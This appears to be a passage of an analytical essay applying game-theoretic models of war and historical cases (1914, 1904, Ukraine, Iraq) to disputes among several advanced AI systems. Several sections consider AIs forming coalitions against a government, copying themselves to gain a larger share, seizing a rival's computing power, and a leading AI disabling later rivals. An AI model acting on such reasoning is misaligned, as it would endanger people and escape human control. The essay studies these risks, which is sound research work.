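Suppose three equally strong AIs disagree about a limit on self-improvement, where 0 means a complete ban and 1 means no limit. A wants 0, B wants 0.5 and C wants 1. Each AI's loss is the distance between the policy and the one it wants. An AI that fights also loses a fixed amount, which is 0.125 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C.

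If agents don't join each other's wars, A can attack B, and the resulting policy is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. A's expected loss is 0.25 from the policy plus 0.125 from the fighting, so A rejects any policy above 0.375. C can also attack B, with an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so C rejects any policy below 0.65. No policy is acceptable to both. Without B, A and C could settle on any policy from 0.4 to 0.625. B's presence lowers the expected loss from war for both A and C, because losing to a moderate is less bad for them than losing to the opposite extreme.

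A third party can also keep the peace. C would lose 0.75 on average by staying out of a war between A and B but only 0.6 by joining, so it would join. A would join a war between B and C for the same reason. An attack on B by either one would therefore start a three-way war, in which A would lose 0.625 and C 0.6, so there is again a bargaining range, from 0.4 to 0.625. Gallop's example is Taiwan, where he thinks China tolerates moderate policies because it expects the United States to join a war.

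This protection can fail. Suppose B wants 0.1 instead of 0.5 and is three times as strong as each of the others, and A's cost of fighting is 0.1. Even if A expects C to join, A rejects any policy above 0.36, while C rejects any policy below 0.4, so they fight even though they have full information and could enforce any deal.

Oddly, A prefers in this example to attack the agent it most nearly agrees with. In practice, A and B might form an alliance. Gallop finds that his results still hold if allies gain only a little from fighting together. If they gain a lot, war becomes less likely, but the wars that do happen involve more participants.

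Gallop also ran the model with 6,888,000 combinations of strength, preferences and cost, and war occurred in 75,051 of them, or about 1 percent. The model selects a policy that everyone will accept whenever one exists, which favors peace. The results show that a third party can make war rational, but not that it usually does. War was generally more common when the states' preferences were further apart, which is a reason to worry about AIs with very different goals.

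The agents in this model can't pay each other. If they could, and if A and C in the first example each expected the other to stay out, B could keep the policy at 0.5 by paying A 0.125 and C 0.15. B would lose much less this way than in a war. Gallop also finds that three states can always divide a good peacefully in his model. His result is compatible with Ray's because Gallop's states fight for themselves, whereas Ray's groups fight together and share what they win.

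A war with an ordinary cause can also spread to a third party. According to *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, private information about one rival can lead a state into war with two. Suppose B is fighting A because it doesn't know A's strength, while B and C know everything about each other. If B wins, it may take over A's computing power and threaten C, so C has a reason to attack while B is still fighting A. Inspections between B and C would not prevent this.

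Power can also shift over time. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose military strength varies partly by chance. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly, because a country that is strong today can win lasting gains but can't be sure of staying strong. AIs whose abilities jump unpredictably during training could face the same incentive to fight.

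Krainin and Wiseman find that peace among less patient countries is easier to keep if the countries are equally strong, or if something preserves the existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect. But in Gallop's simulations, war was more common when countries were equally strong, so there is no general answer to whether a balance of power among several AIs would be safer.

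### What holds coalitions back

The winner of a war between two agents may be too weak to resist a third. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of the stake, each war destroys 0.1 of it, and A would win a war against B 70 percent of the time. If C never attacked, A could expect 0.7 × (0.67 − 0.1) = 0.40 from attacking B, more than the 0.33 it has. But C could attack the weakened winner. If C had an even chance of winning, the second war would leave the final winner with 0.8, and A could expect only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, less than the 0.33 it would keep by leaving B alone.

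But C might welcome a war between the others. If it plans to fight the survivor on these terms, it can expect 0.4 while its rivals do most of the fighting.

The members of a winning coalition may also turn on each other. If A and B defeat C, they have 0.9 left between them, and C is no longer there to help either one. Suppose A would then win a war against B 80 percent of the time, and that war would destroy another 0.1. War would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A, so B could expect to keep at most 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26. That is less than the third it started with, so B should refuse to join the attack on C. Jackson and Morelli's three countries avoid this problem because the two winners are equally strong and can make a stable peace with each other.

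In their 1989 book on the balance of power, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose distinguish between whether states will keep all their territory and whether any state will be destroyed. In their theory, strength comes from resources, and a coalition wins if it holds more than half of the total. If A and B threaten C, C can save itself by giving A enough resources to bring A to exactly half. If each began with a third, C gives up a sixth and keeps a sixth. A gets as much without a war as it could have won by attacking. B will not help A take more than half, since A could then defeat B as well. All three states therefore survive, though any of them could lose territory.

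A balance of power between AIs that are still improving would be fragile. If a breakthrough gave one AI slightly more than half of the total power, the others could not stop it from defeating them one by one.

Jackson and Nei find that alliances alone don't produce a lasting peace. They call a country vulnerable if some allied group could defeat it and its allies outside that group. Without trade, every network of alliances either leaves some country vulnerable or gives some country a reason to add or drop an alliance.

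### Binding promises among three

With more than two agents, the ability to make binding promises can make conflict more likely, because it removes the distrust that discourages coalitions. If A can bind itself never to turn on B, then B can safely help A attack C. Any agreement among all three has to compete with the agreements that each pair could make.

Once all three agents have signed a binding treaty, any division is safe, since nobody can attack. The difficulty is getting them to sign. If c is 0.1, an agent that considers each pair equally likely to form expects 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.3 from the scramble, so it would rather have a guaranteed third, but an agent that already has an offer of 0.45 from a partner would prefer the offer. The agents therefore need to sign the general treaty before any pair starts to negotiate.

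If only some can bind themselves, the result depends on who they are and what they can promise.

| Who can make which promise | Division that is safe when war destroys 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody can promise not to attack | None |
| Only A promises never to attack | A gets at most 0.1, and B and C share the rest |
| A and B both promise never to attack | An equal division |
| A and B can bind themselves, but only to each other | C gets at most 0.1, and A and B share the rest |

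If only A gives up attacking, B and C are the only possible coalition, and they will attack A unless it holds too little to be worth a war. If B gives up attacking too, no coalition can form, because every pair includes A or B. So two trustworthy agents out of three are enough to protect everyone, but the first to make the promise risks being the only one. Each could avoid this risk with a promise that takes effect only if another agent makes the same one.

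The last row could describe two AIs that can verify each other's code but can't verify the promises of a government. The government could not tempt either AI away from the alliance, because neither would believe its offers. There would be no war, but the government would have to settle for almost nothing.

An agent could also protect itself by making attacks on it more destructive. If each agent could commit to destroying a third of the stake when attacked, an equal division would be safe, but any misjudged attack would do much more damage.

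### Copies and mergers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, so the number of agents in a dispute may not be fixed. An agreement to split the stake equally among the agents would give each a reason to copy itself. If A alone among three agents made one copy of itself, it would control two of four shares instead of one of three. The agents would do better to divide the stake in proportion to something harder to copy, such as computing power.

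Copies of an AI agent count as separate parties only if they act independently. A thousand copies that follow one policy are a single party, but copies that pursue different goals could form coalitions against each other. Jackson and Morelli make a similar point about countries. A country's factions can make collective decisions so inconsistent that nobody can bargain with it.

Merging restores peace by reducing the number of sides, to the disadvantage of the agent left out. If A and B merge, the combined agent is certain to defeat C, and the ordinary bargaining range returns. A war would leave the combined agent with 0.9 and C with nothing, so both prefer any settlement that gives C between 0 and 0.1 to war.

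A merger of all three would avoid this, but they would have to agree on how much weight the successor would give each agent's goals. The weights are a division like any other, so if c is below 1/3, some pair could always do better by merging first and confronting the third. A value handshake is therefore harder to arrange among three AIs than between two, even if building a joint successor is easy.

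### Whether several AIs are safer than one

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. If each new AI had a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant AI would give people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as part of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

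They recognize that this depends on how often the AIs would fight, because a lasting war could kill people even if it wasn't about them. Suppose people would survive 10 percent of the time with one AI, half the time with several AIs at peace, and never if those AIs fought a lasting war. Several AIs would then be safer than one only if the chance of such a war was below 80 percent.

One reply is that the AIs' values may not be independent. If most of the AIs are copies of one model, or were trained in similar ways, they may nearly all share humanity's values or nearly all lack them. In the extreme case, a thousand copies of one model give people the same 10 percent chance as a single AI.

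The influence of AIs friendly to humanity depends on how the other AIs are divided as well as on their own share of power. Suppose the friendly AIs have 10 percent of AI power and two hostile blocs have 45 percent each. Any two of the three groups form a majority, so the friendly AIs are as useful an ally as either of the others. If the hostile blocs have 60 and 30 percent instead, the larger one needs no ally, and the friendly AIs can't protect anyone.

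Several AIs may not coexist for long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that tries to disable a later rival before the rival can defend itself. The attack succeeds if the leader can prepare it in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defense. If the rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defense, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare will succeed. If the rival is 15 days behind, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare will come too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that preparing an attack will often take less time than building a defense, particularly in cyberwarfare at low levels of investment. Two AIs that trail the leader could pool their defenses, but only if they can make a reliable agreement before the leader is ready to attack.

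## What the record of human wars shows

Outside simulations, no two AI systems have yet had to choose between a settlement and a war. Predictions about what they would do rest mostly on a model of human wars, so it matters how well the model explains those wars. It fits many of them closely, but several of its explanations often fit the same war, and it is little help in predicting which disputes will end in fighting.

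### Two wars that Fearon explains

Fearon's best evidence that diplomatic warnings can fail to convince comes from July 1914. After German leaders secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, they received several signs that Russia would fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have given the same warning even if it meant to back down. On 18 July the German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

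The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. Revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he might have lost the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British plan for mediation. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder. But Bethmann kept his plans secret partly because of party politics at home, which doesn't fit Fearon's assumption that a state is a unitary actor.

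Fearon is more doubtful about the advantage of striking first. European leaders held extreme views about it in 1914, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons and did not worry about the advantage until late in the crisis. He concludes that it narrowed the bargaining range, so that a few mobilizations were enough to commit both sides to war.

When Russia ordered general mobilization in 1914, a step certain to bring a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated (Debs 2020, *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*). Fey and Ramsay's dice game suggests that rational enemies should not both welcome a war. Debs explains in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (2024) that both can welcome it if each is uncertain about more than one thing.

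Suppose B will fight if it is strong, or if it cares enough about the stake to fight while weak, and A thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, independently of the other. When A sees that B is willing to fight, it should think B is 0.5 / 0.75 = 67 percent likely to be strong. If A had been uncertain only about B's strength, it would now be certain that B is strong. Using the earlier figures, in which a strong B wins 80 percent of the time and a weak B 20 percent, A still gives itself a 40 percent chance of victory, while a strong B gives itself 80 percent.

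The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits the theory better. Russia was nearly certain it would win, and Japan thought its odds were even. If we put Russia's estimate at 0.9, the two estimates add up to 1.4, so a bargaining range would have existed only if the two sides together expected to lose more than 0.4 of the stake by fighting. The Tsar and his advisers did not want an Asian war, which would have drawn resources away from more important places, but they refused repeated Japanese offers because they thought Japan would not dare to attack.

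Much of the disagreement came from secrets. Japan's intelligence service understood Russia's weaknesses in the region well, and Japanese leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Russia would not have believed them if they had announced this, and explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan. Most European observers shared Russia's view. The main exception was Britain, a recent ally of Japan that knew more about Japanese forces, which suggests that missing information mattered more than Russian vanity. A commitment problem may have contributed too, since the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds only if it attacked immediately.

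### Weak states that refuse to give in

Wars happen between very unequal states, even though the weaker side should accept a poor deal if both sides can see the imbalance. Debs lists several, including the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939 and the United States against Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each, the stronger state had at least three times the material capabilities of the weaker, and in one it had 77 times. In February 2022 Russia had about five times Ukraine's capabilities, and most analysts expected it to win quickly. The attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later.

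Many people wondered whether Putin was thinking clearly, but Debs replies that most Western analysts had made the same forecast as he did. Outsiders had also shared the larger power's forecast in 1904.

In Debs's model, a strong state A and a weak state B bargain over a stake in two rounds. A makes an offer in each round, and B accepts it or fights. Each side knows its own strength and resolve but may be unsure of the other's. A first-round fight can settle the dispute for good, and is more likely to do so when the two are very unequal. This tempts A to make a harsh offer, because if B refuses and then collapses, A will never have to concede anything again. B may refuse in the hope of surviving the first battle and finding that A is unwilling to fight a long war, so both sides can see a way to win. If B does survive, an irresolute A makes a generous offer and a resolute A makes a harsher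 one.

Debs illustrates the model with the Pacific War of 1941–45, but it also fits the war in Ukraine and suggests why that war did not end soon after Russia failed to take Kyiv. Russia had learned that Ukraine would not collapse, but neither side had learned how long the other was willing to fight, something battles reveal much less clearly. The fit is weak evidence for the model, because Debs developed it with wars like this one in mind.

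Fearon also suggests that a small state or group may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, and gives the Finns and the Chechens as examples. In a similar model by Todd Sechser, a weak state resists a demand because it expects more to follow. Debs objects that the model links unequal power to war only by assuming that the weak state thinks a second demand is more likely than the strong state does. A strong state with commitments in many places would normally have more reason to worry about its reputation, as American leaders did when they feared that losing one ally to communism would endanger others.

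A strong state may also be unable to make a credible promise to leave a weak one alone. The United States could convincingly threaten Saddam Hussein but could not reassure him, which helps explain why he obstructed inspectors. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear weapons program after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011. So Kim Jong Un had reason to be wary when the American national security adviser proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018.

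This does not fully explain the 2003 Iraq war, because in Debs's model the lack of a believable promise is not enough to cause a war. A weak state that expects the strong one to raise its demands later can insist on better terms now. Coe explains the same war by the rising cost of containment, and the suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons would fit Debs and Monteiro's account of secret arming. The bargaining model allows all of these explanations. Because the war happened only once, with all the supposed causes present, it can't show which of them mattered most.

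### Wars to stop a rival's rise

Fearon thinks that fear of a rising rival has caused more wars than the advantage of striking first. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke doubts this explanation in *War Is in the Error Term* because he can't see how such a war could end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev later took up that puzzle.

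If A attacks a rising B and cripples it, B then has to fear A, so the two should keep fighting until one of them no longer can. Gartzke argues that states would foresee such a ruinous war and avoid it except in extreme cases. If some settlement could end the war early, two fully informed states could have agreed to it before fighting. He concludes that preventive wars must be either rare or actually caused by uncertainty.

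Powell's later work answers much of this. In his model, the danger comes from a coming shift in power, not from one side being stronger. Once A has crippled B, B is weak and expects to stay weak, so it will accept poor terms. No earlier agreement could have had the same effect, because in the example of a rising B, A did better by attacking even if B handed over the whole stake in the first round. More than a third of the wars that Leventoğlu and Slantchev counted ended in total victory for one side, so fights to the finish aren't especially rare either. But that figure doesn't show how the wars began, and a war fought for other reasons can also end in conquest.

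### Measuring who would win

Tests that cover many wars usually need an estimate of each side's chance of victory. The standard choice is the capability ratio, which compares two states' material resources. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. They used machine learning to build another score from the same data and report that it predicts outcomes about ten times as well. Because the ratio predicts so poorly, a tenfold improvement can still leave most of the error. If the ratio removed 2 percent of the error in a blind guess, for example, a score ten times as good would remove 20 percent.

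A poor measure of strength can hide a real effect. Suppose war breaks out in 10 percent of evenly matched disputes and 2 percent of lopsided ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the ratio classifies each kind correctly 55 percent of the time. War would then break out in 6.4 percent of the disputes classed as even and 5.6 percent of those classed as lopsided. Seeing so small a difference, a researcher might well conclude that the balance of power has no effect on war.

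Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study by Reed and colleagues using their own score and reached a different conclusion. According to *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a summary of their article, conflict is most likely when the state that gets less from the existing arrangement is much stronger than the other. The bargaining model also suggests a risk of war in that case. If A holds 30 percent of a territory but would win a war for all of it 70 percent of the time, A can credibly threaten to fight and has to guess how much B will concede. If A already held 70 percent, neither side could gain by fighting, so neither could credibly threaten to.

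The new score needs independent checks, because errors have inflated machine-learning results about war before. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examined four papers that claimed machine learning could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team filled in missing values for its training and test data together, so information about the test cases leaked into the training. Two others reused a data set with the same kind of flaw, and the fourth included variables that stood in for the outcome. After correction, none of the complex models was substantially better than logistic regression.

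Broad measures are also poor guides to particular wars. *Deficiency of Disparity*, whose cases include the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Ukraine, attributes the results to the sides' ability to project power, their doctrine and readiness, and the limits that geography and politics placed on them. Outsiders may have sided with the larger power in 1904 and 2022 because they lacked information that Japan and Ukraine were hiding. Another possible reason is that they gave too much weight to size and would have sided with the larger power even with all the facts. Only the first explanation supports Fearon's account.

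### Disputes that leave no record

The capability ratio may also predict outcomes better than the record of wars suggests. When one state is obviously stronger, the weaker one has good reason to give way without a fight, so the disputes that turn violent are disproportionately those whose outcome was hard to foresee.

Researchers who study lawsuits have the same difficulty, because they see verdicts only in the cases that go to trial. Waldfogel's *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* describes two theories of why cases reach trial, which predict different verdicts. In the first, a trial happens when the plaintiff is by chance more optimistic than the defendant. As fewer cases go to trial, plaintiffs should win closer to half of them, whatever share of the original plaintiffs had good cases. In the second, one party knows how strong its case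 is and goes to trial only when it expects to win, so it should win nearly every trial.

Wars should show the same distortion. In the earlier example of hidden strength, B would win half the time on average if every dispute ended in war. But only a strong B fights, so B wins 80 percent of the wars that happen. A historian who knew only about those wars would think A had been reckless, even though A's offer was the best it could make with the information it had.

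Quiet settlements are even harder to study. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 disputes end in private agreements that nobody records, 100 become public crises, and 30 of those crises become wars. Now suppose mutual inspections allow 950 disputes to end quietly, and 20 of the remaining 50 become wars. Inspections have cut the number of wars by a third. But the share of crises that end in war has risen from 30 to 40 percent, because the inspections resolved the easier disputes before they became public. Someone with data only on crises would conclude that inspections make war more likely.

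### Why the next war is hard to predict

Individual wars might be unpredictable even with perfect records. Gartzke argues that uncertainty and incentives to bluff are necessary for most wars but never sufficient. If these conditions always led to war, states that preferred a deal would reveal that preference to avoid fighting. States with the same secrets and motives to lie must therefore sometimes fight and sometimes settle, depending on things neither side knew. If a state had known of a factor that made war more likely, it would have adjusted its demand. Gartzke compares this to a stock market, where prices already reflect whatever investors can predict.

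He concludes that researchers who correctly identified every pair of states in these conditions would see them fight about half the time. If they fought less often, he argues, some states would be making a consistent mistake. He supports this with a version of Fearon's $100 game in which A doesn't know B's cost of war. A demands the most that a B with average costs would accept, and half of all Bs refuse.

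But that isn't A's best demand. Let B's cost be equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $50, and let A's cost be $20, as in Gartzke's example. Demanding $75 leads to war half the time and is worth $52.50 to A on average. Demanding $65 leads to war 30 percent of the time and is worth $54.50. A does better by being more cautious, because being refused costs it more than asking for a little too little. As in Fearon's general model, the chance of war falls as A's own cost rises:

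| A's cost of war | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $75 | 50% |
| $10 | $70 | 40% |
| $20 | $65 | 30% |
| $30 | $60 | 20% |
| $40 | $55 | 10% |
| $50 | $50 | none |

War can also be more likely than not. In the earlier example of a resolute or reluctant B, if 60 percent of Bs were resolute, A would still do best to demand 0.8 and would fight 60 percent of the time. The theory therefore allows predictions about how often wars happen, which researchers can test if they can measure the costs. Gartzke's argument still holds within each row of the table. When the chance of war is 30 percent, for example, A cannot tell which Bs will refuse.

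This limits what case studies can establish. The conditions that led to a war will also have been present in some disputes that ended peacefully, so one peaceful counterexample doesn't refute a historian's explanation. Gartzke therefore favors large samples that include peaceful disputes. He expects the theory to be most useful for identifying states that won't fight, such as those with no serious disagreement or no means of attacking each other. He also sees promise in comparing groups of states that differ in how well they can communicate their resolve.

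A researcher would need about 290 crises of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 30 percent and a 20 percent risk of war at the usual significance level, and would also have to know which kind each crisis was.

### What carries over to AI

Some failures of the model come from human weaknesses. Blainey blamed mutual optimism on patriotic moods, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. If such errors explain many wars, the model fits human history less well, but that is no reason to expect war between agents that don't make these errors, and it may be a reason to expect fewer wars.

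Other errors may be harder to remove. Two AIs that could prove their strength would avoid the mistakes observers made about Japan in 1904 and Ukraine in 2022 if those mistakes happened because the crucial facts were secret. But if the observers would have been wrong even with all the facts, the AIs would also have to be much better at forecasting wars. Carroll and Kenkel could build a better score than the capability ratio because they had records of past disputes to learn from. AIs have no such history with each other, and forecasters who rely on measures like total computing power could repeat the ratio's errors.

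Greater rationality would also make individual wars harder to predict. An observer can notice a leader's vanity or prejudice and take it into account. But if two AIs adjust their demands to everything they can foresee, then by Gartzke's argument they will fight only because of something they could not foresee. An outside forecaster with less information than either AI could at best estimate how often such AIs would fight.

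Researchers can estimate that rate more easily for AIs than for states, because they can run the same dispute hundreds of times. They can also assign each agent's cost of war, whereas historians often have to infer a state's cost from whether it fought, which makes the theory almost impossible to refute. Two groups of 290 runs would cost little, and the data would include every quiet settlement. The experiments with language models described earlier already record peaceful games as well as wars, though few vary hidden costs in this way.

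The selection problem could return once companies use AI agents to negotiate real contracts. Investigators would examine a breakdown that ended in a lawsuit or an attack, while thousands of ordinary agreements would remain in private logs. Developers could prevent this by counting all negotiations, including the uneventful ones, and recording what each agent knew when it made its final offer.
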